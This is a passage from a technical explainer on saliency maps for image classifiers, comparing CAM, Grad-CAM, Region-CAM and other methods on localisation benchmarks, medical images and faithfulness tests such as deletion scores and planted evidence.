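| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Centred blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Trained on a few annotated pictures | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

No method improved on CAM in every case. HaS had the largest average gain across all three data sets, at 0.2 points. The choice of network mattered much more. On CUB, CAM scored 62.1 with Inception and 73.2 with ResNet.

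ADL, HaS and ACoL scored higher when Choe and colleagues set them to erase less, so the erasing, which was meant to widen the maps, seems to have made them worse. A wider map doesn't help if it spreads onto context, such as the water around a duck.

The methods were also unreliable. On CUB, 43% of the training runs with ACoL and 37% with SPG failed to converge, and about two-thirds of the random settings tried gave a lower score than the centred blob.

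CAM scores 63.5 on ImageNet, but the blob scores more than 50 while ignoring the picture. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) had already reported that a centrally placed box beat two earlier localisation methods on ImageNet, because so many of its pictures have a large object in the centre. The blob's score varies between data sets, so a saliency method's score on a new data set means little without the blob's score for comparison.

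The network trained on annotated pictures had 10 pictures per class for ImageNet and 5 for CUB. For OpenImages, Choe and colleagues give the number as 5 in some places and 25 in others. On CUB, one picture per class was enough to score 92.4, because the network could learn what birds look like from all 200 pictures. On ImageNet, where the classes have less in common, the network needed 8 to 10 pictures per class to score higher than CAM.

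Someone who only wants to find objects would therefore do better to train a network on a few annotated pictures than to use them to tune a saliency method. This doesn't apply to someone using CAM to study a classifier, because a separate network trained to mark pixels can't explain the classifier's label.

Choe and colleagues later criticised their own decision to keep the version of each network that located objects best at any point during training. Localisation fluctuates a lot early in training, so some of the best scores were due to luck. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, they instead used the final version of each network and new measures, MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and PxAP averaged over classes for CUB and OpenImages.

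| Method (revised measures) | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Centred blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Trained on a few annotated pictures | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

The conclusion held, and all five later methods now did worse than CAM on average, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. But on CUB, CAM had scored higher on ResNet than on VGG with boxes (73.2 against 71.1), and with masks it scored lower (66.6 against 75.4). The switch to final versions may explain some of this reversal. The rest would mean that ResNet covered the birds' actual shapes less well than VGG, despite having better boxes.

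### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved the maps without retraining the classifier. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) evened out the map within groups of similar pixels. Using the same ResNet-38 classifier throughout, they compared this method with four older ones, including Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, and LayerCAM, which combines maps from several layers.

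They compute the IoU for each category over all pictures and report the average across categories, called mean IoU. The background counts as one of the 21 categories in PASCAL VOC. The columns labelled "best" use the most favourable threshold for each method, and the last column averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Method | VOC training set, best | COCO validation set, best | VOC training set, average |
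|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| LayerCAM | 54.0 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Region-CAM | 60.1 | 36.4 | 38.4 |

LayerCAM's lead of 7.5 points over CAM on VOC disappears in the last column, which averages over thresholds. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that only a few places in LayerCAM's maps stay bright, so the marked region shrinks quickly as the threshold rises. Region-CAM keeps its lead, which suggests its maps are better overall, not just at one threshold. The average is a harsh test, though, because it includes thresholds nobody would choose.

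CAM and Grad-CAM differ by 6 points on COCO, which is odd because in an ordinary ResNet the two methods give the same map after rescaling. If this ResNet-38 has the usual final layers, the gap comes from other processing steps. Such steps could easily explain gains of a few points between papers too.

Cai and Abhayaratne tested maps from VGG16 on ImageNet, counting a result as correct only if it had both the correct label and a good box. Grad-CAM scored 43.6%, Grad-CAM++ 45.4%, LayerCAM 47.2% and Region-CAM 51.7%. Ten years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had reached 42.8% with plain CAM on their VGG network.

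Cai and Abhayaratne also tested an intermediate stage of Region-CAM that only adds up the positive gradients at several layers. On VOC with ResNet-38 it scored 54.1, well above CAM. On ImageNet with VGG16 it reached 43.1%, slightly below Grad-CAM. They attribute the noise in these gradients to VGG16's max pooling, which agrees with the earlier evidence on the source of the grain. Gradients at inner layers can therefore locate objects about as well as a class activation map or better, depending on the network.

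Using a single threshold for all images remains a weakness. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, drew boxes around ships and aircraft in satellite radar images. In one example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a good box, 30% included too much background, and higher values cut off part of the object. Judging by eye from a few examples, they found that the best threshold varied considerably from image to image. A benchmark score at one best threshold can hide this variation.

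There is less evidence for vision transformers. Cai and Abhayaratne list a mean IoU of 61.7 on the VOC training set for MCTformer, a transformer built for weakly supervised segmentation, compared with 46.5 for CAM on ResNet-38. Convolutional networks adapted for the same purpose reached up to 62.3, so MCTformer's advantage appears to come from the adaptation rather than the transformer design. Adding Region-CAM's averaging step raised MCTformer's score to 64.2.

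When Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on ordinary transformer classifiers, they measured only the share of each map's total value that fell inside the object's bounding box. DAVE scored clearly higher than the other methods on that measure, but this doesn't show that its maps cover more of the object.

### Medical images

A map that marks the wrong part of a scan could mislead doctors. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays, using expert outlines of ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

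Other medical papers report very different figures for similar maps. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports a mean IoU of 0.82 between class activation maps and doctors' outlines, but on only 20 images. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images, and the brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly under 3 mm wide or low in contrast.

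At the other extreme, *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of 0.08 between Grad-CAM and experts' lesion masks. At that IoU, two regions of equal size share only about 15% of their area. The paper nevertheless calls the agreement in its example images compelling evidence that the network had learned real signs of disease. A few selected examples cannot outweigh such a low average, although the average does not prove that the network used the wrong features.

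Lesion size alone could account for much of the spread. For example, the only bright cell of a 7 × 7 map might be centred exactly on a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels in a 224-pixel picture. After bilinear enlargement, the region above 20% of the maximum covers about 1,960 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,960, or 0.05. At a threshold of 50%, it is 0.16. The same grid can reach 0.83 on a 96-pixel square. An IoU of 0.05 may therefore come from a map centred exactly on a tiny lesion or from one that misses the lesion almost entirely.

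For medical images, the review *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* lists an IoU of 0.090 for a transformer-based method, 0.045 for RISE (which hides random parts of the picture), 0.027 for Grad-CAM and 0.021 for SmoothGrad. The values come from earlier studies, so the ranking may reflect differences between the studies as well as between the methods. The pointing game is more informative when IoU is this low. A random point would hit the 10-pixel lesion only 0.2% of the time, so a high hit rate is unlikely to be luck.

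Some researchers ask doctors to rate the maps instead of outlining the disease. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays. They judged that 95% of the maps agreed completely or partially with the expected region, and they rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from images the network had classified correctly, so the ratings do not show how plausible the maps look when it is wrong. "Partial agreement" is also a much looser standard than an IoU, because a map could meet it while missing most of the disease.

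## Can a map be made to follow the object's outline?

Saliency maps can follow an object's outline closely if researchers add detail from the photograph's colours, a second model, the classifier's pixel gradients or early layers, or a search for the pixels that most affect the output. A border taken from the photograph or a second model can make the map match the object much better without revealing anything new about the classifier.

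In an invented picture, a brown dog on a lawn covers 5,000 pixels, 1,000 of them on its head. A saliency map marks exactly the head, so its IoU with the dog is 0.20. A program then extends the marked region to all adjoining pixels of a similar brown. The region now covers the whole dog and 250 pixels of bare soil, so the IoU rises to 5,000/5,250, or about 0.95.

The program compared colours and did not run the classifier again. Suppose one classifier recognises dogs by the head alone, and another uses the whole body but its map peaks on the head. Both end up with the same mask. Blurring the dog's body and recording the class score would distinguish them, because only the second classifier's score should fall much.

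The larger mask is harmless if the aim is to cut the dog out of the picture, since a person can check it against the photograph. But anyone who takes it as evidence that the classifier uses the whole dog will wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a dog whose head is behind a fence. Refinement can also hide a fault in the classifier, such as partial reliance on a watermark in the corner. The original map may mark both the watermark and the head, but a program that keeps only the largest connected region removes the watermark from the map.

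### Borders from the photograph's colours

Simonyan and colleagues used a colour program called GraphCut to extend their gradient maps. They took the object's colours from the pixels where the map was brightest and the background's from those where it was dimmest, and described each group of colours with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves.

GraphCut then labels every pixel as object or background. It weighs how well the pixel's colour fits each group against a penalty for drawing a border between neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest connected region and drew a box around it for each of the five most probable classes.

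The saliency-map method in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation competition, without using location annotations for training. The winner, which used them, had an error of 29.9%. The same team's entry from the year before also used them, but had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" gives no figure for thresholding the saliency map without GraphCut, so we can't tell how much the image's colours contributed. A useful control is to start GraphCut from a map that ignores the classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with a related program, GrabCut, by giving it a central blob. The blob scored about 10 points below the gradient map, which means that much of the final overlap needed no information from the classifier.

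### Superpixels

*XRAI* (2019) divides a picture into superpixels, which are small groups of adjoining pixels with similar colours. It computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone assigns too little attribution to dark pixels. It then starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the superpixel with the most attribution per unit of area, so one of 200 pixels with a total attribution of 40 is added before one of 1,000 pixels with a total of 100. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) points out that other saliency methods can replace integrated gradients in this procedure.

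The result depends on where the colour program places the superpixel borders. If one superpixel covers both the dog's head and body, they get the same value. The body stays dark if it is in a separate superpixel with no attribution of its own.

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues tested the effect of these borders directly. They divided each picture into about 300 superpixels and gave each one the average of its guided backpropagation values. They compared superpixels made from the picture's colours, from colours and gradients together, and from gradients alone. The table gives the deletion scores for each type on ImageNet, where lower is better.

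| Map | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| SWAG, regions from colours | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, regions from colours and gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 |
| SWAG, regions from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, no regions | 0.051 | 0.074 |

The SWAG scores improved as the region borders depended less on colour, and the map without regions scored best. By this test, aligning the borders with edges in the picture made the maps less faithful.

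The ranking changed when Hartley and colleagues removed the salient pixels from a set of dog photographs and trained new networks on what remained. Lower scores are again better, and all three versions of SWAG scored about 0.32, Grad-CAM 0.34 and guided backpropagation 0.44. A map that fades outwards from the centre scored 0.39. Removing thin lines leaves fur beside them for a new network to learn from, whereas removing a region can take out a whole feature. But like Shah and colleagues' retraining test, this one does not show what the original classifier used.

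A control experiment kept the colour regions and changed the values inside them. On ResNet50, the deletion score was 0.119 with guided backpropagation, 0.188 with an edge detector, 0.190 with the plain gradient and 0.210 with random noise. The choice of values affected the score, but the plain gradient did no better than an edge detector after pooling over colour regions.

Regions that follow the picture's edges do not guarantee a better box either. On ResNet50, SWAG with colour regions had a localisation error of 51–57%, depending on the threshold, compared with 44–46% for Grad-CAM and about 48% for the map centred on the picture.

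### Random fields and segmentation models

Researchers often refine class activation maps to make training labels for a segmentation network. They commonly use a conditional random field (CRF), which favours labels that agree with the map and penalises different labels on nearby pixels of similar colour. In the dog picture, a CRF could extend the label from the head across the brown fur, much as GraphCut does.

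Oh et al. (2017), in *Exploiting Saliency for Object Segmentation from Image Level Labels*, tested CRFs on PASCAL VOC 2012. Using one CRF while training the segmentation network and another on its output raised the mean IoU by 12.9 points, to 50.4. They call the gain fragile. Different but equally reasonable CRF settings lowered the result by 5.2 points, and switching to maps from a classifier that was about as good at both naming and locating objects lowered it by 5.4 points.

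They argue that finding a point on an object is a different problem from finding its extent, and that image labels alone give very little information about extent. They therefore added a second model that finds the object a person would notice first, whatever its class. They trained it on about 11,000 photographs with boxes around the main object, excluding all PASCAL categories. They then gave each region it found the class of the class activation map that touched it.

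| Source of the training labels | Mean IoU of the segmentation network |
|---|---|
| Class activation maps alone | 38.7 |
| Second model alone, with a class picked at random from the picture's labels | 45.8 |
| Both together | 51.2 |
| Class activation maps with perfect object masks | 56.9 |

The second model, without any class activation maps, produced better training labels than the maps alone. Adding the maps improved the labels by a further 5.4 points by helping to assign the classes. Most of the improvement in shape therefore came from a model that used no information about how the classifier made its decisions.

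This is not a drawback for making segmentation labels. Oh and colleagues' network, with a CRF applied to its output, scored 56.7 on the test set, about 80% of the score of a network trained on hand-drawn masks. The quality of the starting map still matters. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced CAM with Grad-CAM in Kolesnikov and Lampert's training method, which also aligns segments with edges in the picture, the IoU rose from 44.6 to 49.6.

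Newer methods use Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them. *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhanced Pseudo Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses labels from class activation maps to select and combine Segment Anything's masks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) reports that an approach of this kind improved the mean IoU of labels from five earlier methods by 6.2% on average. Other researchers prompt Segment Anything with a point, scribble or box to produce the mask.

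Cai and Abhayaratne object to combining Segment Anything with methods that are supposed to learn only from image labels, because its training data contained more than a billion masks. Their objection is about fair comparison, so someone who only needs good masks can ignore it.

Such a mask can be a less informative explanation than the map it replaced. A bright patch on a dog's head and one on its tail could both select the same mask of the whole dog, losing the original map's distinction between head and tail. A researcher can check for this in a real picture by moving the bright patch to another part of the object. If the mask stays the same, its outline does not depend on which part the classifier's map marked.

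### Multiplying by guided backpropagation

Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine lines from the classifier's backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Suppose guided backpropagation has the value 5 on edges in both a dog's head and its body, while Grad-CAM has the value 0.8 on the head and 0 on the body. The product is 4 on the head's edges and 0 on the body's, so the combined map shows the head in detail but does not recover the body that Grad-CAM missed.

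In a test of whether the combined maps distinguish between classes, 43 online workers were asked which of two kinds of object a map depicted. The test used 90 combinations of picture and category, from photographs containing exactly two kinds of object. The workers were right in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the combination turned an uninformative map into a moderately informative one.

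They also covered patches of 2,510 pictures and recorded how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding the fine lines to Grad-CAM increased the correlation by only 0.007. Covering whole patches is too coarse to test individual lines, but the result gives little reason to trust the lines more than Grad-CAM's blob.

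The lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map need to be tested separately, because guided backpropagation partly copies the picture and barely changes with the class. A researcher can keep the Grad-CAM map and replace the guided backpropagation map with one from a randomised network. If the combined map stays nearly the same, its detail does not depend on what the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed under randomisation, which suggests that this will often happen.

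### Finer grids from earlier layers

The classifier's early layers are another source of detail because their feature maps have more cells. But their filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the same kind of edge can be relevant on a dog and irrelevant on a fence. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all positions, so it cannot separate the dog's edges from the fence's.

LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead weights each location by its own gradient, as *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a paper on retinal images, explains. It sets negative gradients to zero:

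LayerCAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose an edge filter has the value 1 on both the dog's ear and the fence, with gradients of 2 and −2. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM's map is blank at both places. LayerCAM's map has a value of 2 at the ear and 0 at the fence. Researchers can then combine the maps from several layers. The deep layers show roughly where the object is, and the early layers add detail.

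However, Cai and Abhayaratne point out that LayerCAM's highlighted regions are broken into several separate bright points on the same object. Early layers also contain noise, which *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) tries to reduce.

Region-CAM, Cai and Abhayaratne's own method, fills the gaps by averaging. It works in three steps:

1. At each of several layers, it sets the negative gradients of the class score to zero and adds up the rest over the feature maps. The sums from the different layers, enlarged to a common size, are added together.
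2. At four layers, it sorts the locations into 10 groups with similar features, using the clustering method k-means.
3. It replaces every value in the combined gradient map with the average of its group, first for the deepest of the four layers and then for each earlier one.

Averaging over groups from all four layers raised the score on the PASCAL VOC training set from 54.1 to 60.1. Using only the groups from the earliest layer left the score at 54.1, even though their borders followed the objects most closely, and using only those from the deepest of the four raised it to 55.9. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that the deeper groups separate the object from the background, which allows the earlier ones to refine the border. Using 5 or 25 groups instead of 10 lowered the score by about 2 points.

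In the dog picture, suppose the first step gives each of the head's 1,000 pixels a value of 1 and the body's 4,000 pixels a value of 0. If one group contains the whole dog, averaging gives all 5,000 pixels a value of 0.2. The total is still 1,000 and the mask now fits the dog, but the new map no longer shows that all the evidence came from the head.

These groups come from the classifier's features, so they show which places the network represents similarly, but not which places raise the score for "dog". Cai and Abhayaratne describe the boundary information from early layers as the same for every class.

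The Region-CAM paper also tested whether its maps mark the pixels the classifier uses, by covering every pixel above 85% of a map's maximum. VGG16's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM, compared with 62.5% for Grad-CAM and 68.5% for LayerCAM. But this rule can cover much more of the picture with one method than with another. Region-CAM gives whole groups of pixels the same value, while LayerCAM has only a few very bright points, so Region-CAM may have hidden more of each picture. Covering the same number of pixels with every method would be a fairer test.

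### Searching for the pixels that matter

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, search for a mask by changing the picture and running the classifier again. Their method, FGVis, gives every colour value of every pixel its own mask value between 0 and 1, then multiplies the picture by the mask. A mask value of 0 replaces the pixel's colour with the average colour of the training images.

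In the version they call the preservation game, the program looks for the mask that minimises

φ + λ × (the sum of the mask values)

Here φ is small when the masked picture keeps its original class, and λ sets the penalty for keeping pixels. The deletion game maximises the same expression, so the aim is to destroy the prediction while removing as little as possible.

The preservation and deletion games can mark different pixels. In the earlier example, with three object pixels of value 1 and a score capped at 1, keeping any one pixel preserves the score, but lowering the score requires changing all three. A preservation mask could therefore omit two pixels as useful as the one it keeps. In real networks, however, Wagner and colleagues found that the deletion game usually marked fewer pixels.

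Such a search can also create false evidence, because a program that controls every pixel may find a pattern that fools the network, like an adversarial perturbation. Wagner and colleagues prevent this by limiting what the masked picture can activate. If a unit after a rectifier has the value 2 for the original picture, it may take any value from 0 to 2 for the masked one, and a unit at 0 must stay at 0. The program discards gradients through units that break this rule.

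The rule was tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by searching for evidence of a class to which the network gave an extremely low probability. Without the rule, the search produced a picture of that class every time on all four networks. With it, the search succeeded in 0.2% of cases on VGG16 and never on the other three.

Most of the pixels that FGVis highlighted lay on the edges of objects. For the dog, it might highlight a few lines around the eyes and muzzle and nothing on the body. Such a mask would have a low IoU, but changing its pixels would change the classifier's output, which has not been shown for borrowed outlines. The network's architecture also affects the pattern, since the masks for ResNet50 showed a grid as well as edges.

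FGVis had a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.108 for RISE. This comparison favours FGVis because Wagner and colleagues made its masks with the deletion game and then scored them by deletion. A separate test used colour. The masks kept mostly yellow on school buses, but edges and little colour on minivans. If the masks were faithful, changing the colours should affect recognition of the buses more. When the researchers swapped the colour channels, VGG16 still recognised 83% of the 21 minivans it had originally classified correctly, but only 8% of the 42 school buses.

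## Does a better match with the object make a better explanation?

A closer match makes a saliency map better for finding the object. It makes the map a better explanation only if the classifier used the whole object, which we can't determine from the map's outline. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes two ways that judging maps by eye can fail. If the network used something other than the object, viewers may accept a wrong map because it confirms what they expected. If the network used the object but the map marks something else, viewers can't tell whether the map or the network is wrong.

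| | Map marks the object | Map marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the object | Correct, high overlap | Wrong, low overlap |
| Classifier uses something else | Wrong, high overlap | Correct, low overlap |

A map that closely overlaps the object is correct if the classifier uses the object (top row) and wrong if it doesn't (bottom row). Scoring explanations by overlap therefore assumes that the classifier uses the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accordingly treats agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility, but *AttributionLab* describes such comparisons as useful for debugging.

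### Overlap as a warning sign

In some tasks, a classifier should rely only on the object. A tumour detector should respond to the tumour, and an animal classifier should recognise a cow that isn't in a meadow. If much of what the map highlights in these tasks lies outside the object, either the classifier is using a shortcut or the map is wrong, and both are worth investigating.

But overlap does not reveal every shortcut. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) mention two known from photographs, recognizing cows by grass and fire trucks by red paint. Grass lies outside the cow's outline, but a classifier that relies on red paint could produce a map that matches the truck perfectly, because the paint lies inside the truck's outline.

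Oh and colleagues used overlap as a warning sign. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect prostate tumours in small square tiles of tissue. Some networks received infrared images with ten wavelength bands, and others received ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared images contain more chemical information, yet the networks trained on them reached a test accuracy of only 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for those trained on colour images.

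The researchers kept the brightest 1–10% of each Grad-CAM++ map and counted a success if any of it touched the tumour. They rejected IoU because a network can label a tile correctly by detecting only part of a tumour. If a tumour fills 30% of a tile and the marked region covers 10% of the tile, the IoU is at most 0.33, even if that region lies entirely on the tumour. The infrared networks succeeded less often than those trained on stained tissue.

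Counting any overlap as a match is lenient, because five small random spots would touch a tumour that fills 30% of the tile 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The difference between two networks on the same tiles is therefore more informative than either network's score. The pathologists' labels also came from the stained images, which may have given the networks trained on those images an advantage.

However, another experiment confirmed that the infrared networks' poor overlap with the tumours reflected a real fault. Oh and colleagues replaced every image with its average colour, or its average spectrum for infrared, and trained new networks on these. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for stained tissue but by less than half a point for infrared. The infrared networks trained on full images had evidently gained almost nothing from the spatial arrangement within each tile.

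In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) go further and treat higher overlap as a sign of greater faithfulness. Their network represents each bird species by five of 50 shared features, such as a red eye. On average, 83.4% of the total value of its Grad-CAM maps fell on the bird, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They reason that the bird can be considered the region responsible for the label.

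But they applied the same saliency method to two networks. The new network may rely less on the background, in which case Grad-CAM could be equally faithful to both. Blanking the background and measuring how much accuracy each network loses would help settle this.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also would not expect an overlap of 100%, because the region around the bird's edge helps describe its shape and so causes activity both on and off the mask. In the six-pixel example, half of the contrast filter's gradient map likewise lies off the object.

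The effect can be just as large in two dimensions. Suppose the object is a square 96 pixels wide, and a classifier uses only a strip that extends 8 pixels to either side of its outline. The strip covers 6,144 pixels, and 2,816 of them, or 46%, lie on the object. A map that marks exactly this strip correctly shows what the classifier uses, although more than half of the marked area lies outside the object.

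### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid assuming what a classifier uses by building a data set in which they know what predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify existing data sets for this purpose. In a simple version, a researcher gives photographs random labels, A or B, and then adds a small mark to every picture labelled A. Nothing else in the pictures predicts the label, so a network that labels 95% of new pictures correctly must be using the mark. If one of these pictures shows a dog, a map that matches the dog is wrong about what the network used.

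Zhou, Booth and colleagues found several deficiencies in saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, and they recommend testing new methods on planted evidence before deploying them. A method's performance can depend on the evidence planted. Gradient maps did well on Birchfield's car pictures, where the white square was always in the same corner, but not on BlockMNIST, where the digit could be in either block.

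Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, took another approach and pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), this gave about 100,000 images, with each object scaled to between a third and a half of the scene. The same image can then have an object label for one network and a scene label for another.

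Yang and Kim checked that the scene network did not rely on the objects. It was more accurate on scenes without them, and removing the object raised its confidence for 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly and left it about the same for the rest. A saliency method should therefore give the pasted object less importance than the scene pixels it covers. A map of the scene network that matched the object's mask would be close to the worst possible explanation.

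This argument applies to maps of evidence for a class, such as Grad-CAM, whose ReLU removes negative values. It applies less well to maps of the size of a plain gradient, which show sensitivity in either direction. If removing the object raises the network's confidence, the object was lowering the score, and a bright gradient on it may be correct.

### Image grids

In the grid pointing game, researchers join pictures of different classes into one image, often a 2 × 2 grid. They make a map for each class and measure what share of its positive total falls on that class's picture. In a 2 × 2 grid, a map with equal values everywhere would score 25%. Gairola and colleagues used this test to compare their two equivalent final layers.

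A map can get a low score and still be correct, because every picture in the grid can influence every class score. The score for "duck" may depend on water in the neighbouring picture of a boat. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore designed a stricter test called DiFull. They pass each picture through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head, so the other three pictures cannot affect its score. Any importance a map assigns to them is an error.

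Suppose a class score depends only on the upper-left picture in the grid, and one filter has the value 1 throughout that picture and 2 throughout the lower-right one. The gradient is then 1 at each cell in the upper-left picture and 0 at every other cell.

| | Upper left (connected) | Lower right (disconnected) | Other two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter value | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
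| Grad-CAM on the whole grid | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient × value at each cell | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the gradient over all four pictures gives 0.25, so two-thirds of the Grad-CAM map falls on a picture that cannot affect the score, much as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment. The plain gradient at the pixels avoids this error because the disconnected pictures have no path to the score.

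The plain gradient would get a perfect score here even if its map of the upper-left picture were pure speckle. DiFull can show that a map marks places that could not have mattered, but not whether it marks the right places within the connected picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele also propose a more natural version, DiPart, which only partly controls the flow of information.

They also compare methods at the same layers of the network, as does a later paper that uses the same tests, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). An ordinary comparison of gradient maps with Grad-CAM doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer.

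### Insertion and deletion

Tests with planted evidence require special images and often a specially trained network. Insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove pixels in order of their saliency, work with any classifier and photograph. Each score is the class probability averaged over the process, so a lower score is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

The earlier example of a brown dog shows how deletion differs from overlap. The dog covers 5,000 of the picture's 50,000 pixels, and its head accounts for 1,000 of those. One map marks only the head and another marks the whole dog evenly. Suppose one classifier uses only the head and another uses the whole dog. Suppose also that each classifier's probability falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to how many of the pixels it uses the program has removed. The program removes pixels with equal saliency in random order.

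| Map | IoU with the dog | Deletion, classifier uses the head | Deletion, classifier uses the whole dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Whole dog | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The map of the whole dog has the higher IoU whichever classifier it is meant to explain. The deletion metric correctly ranks it worse for the first classifier and better for the second.

The altered images in these tests look unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may drop because an image is strange rather than because the program has removed the evidence. Tests of a gradient map tend to delete scattered pixels, while tests of Grad-CAM tend to delete blocks. Deleting 100 isolated pixels creates up to 400 new pixel borders, whereas deleting a block of 10 × 10 pixels creates 40. If the network's early filters respond to the new borders, a speckled map may get a better deletion score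 because its deletions create more of them.

Some methods also resemble the tests, because both alter the image. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that this may be why these methods often score better than methods that use gradients. Their results for ResNet50 without their filter include both the insertion score minus the deletion score and μFidelity, which blanks random sets of pixels.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
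|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion (hides one region at a time) | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Sobol (hides several regions at once) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Resembling the test is evidently not enough for a good score, since occlusion barely beats the plain gradient. RISE scores best of all 13 unfiltered methods on the first measure and worst on μFidelity. The rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.36, though it rises to about 0.73 without RISE. If two measures of faithfulness differ this much, neither can serve as the correct standard for judging overlap.

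Guided backpropagation scores as well as Grad-CAM on insertion minus deletion, although its maps hardly change when the class changes or the weights are randomised. Maps that highlight outlines may score well here, as in Binder and colleagues' blurring test, because changing an object's edges disrupts the model's output so much.

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tried to make the altered images less strange by filling in the removed areas with image-completion networks. They also tried training the classifier on masked pictures to make such pictures familiar. But this training changes the classifier, and so does the remove-and-retrain test, which deletes the salient pixels and trains new networks on what is left.

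### Do the two kinds of score rank methods alike?

Phang and colleagues directly compared two ways of training a small network to draw masks from a ResNet-50's internal features. They trained one version against a single fixed classifier and the other against a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked pictures. They explain that the pool version is meant to find every region that any classifier might use, so it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

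Every mask had to preserve the class when the program kept only the masked region. When the program removed that region instead, the remaining picture had to either make the classifier uncertain or lower the probability of the correct class. Besides localisation error on ImageNet and PxAP on OpenImages, Phang and colleagues report the "saliency metric". It draws a box around the marked region, enlarges that part of the picture and gives it to the classifier:

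saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the fraction of the image inside the box and p is the probability of the correct class. Lower scores are better, so small boxes that keep p high score best.

| Trained against | Aim when the region is removed | Localisation error | PxAP | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | Uncertainty | 35.7% | 57.3 | 0.07 |
| One classifier | Lower class probability | 38.0% | 55.0 | 0.08 |
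| Pool of classifiers | Uncertainty | 33.4% | 60.2 | 0.13 |
| Pool of classifiers | Lower class probability | 33.8% | 60.9 | 0.16 |

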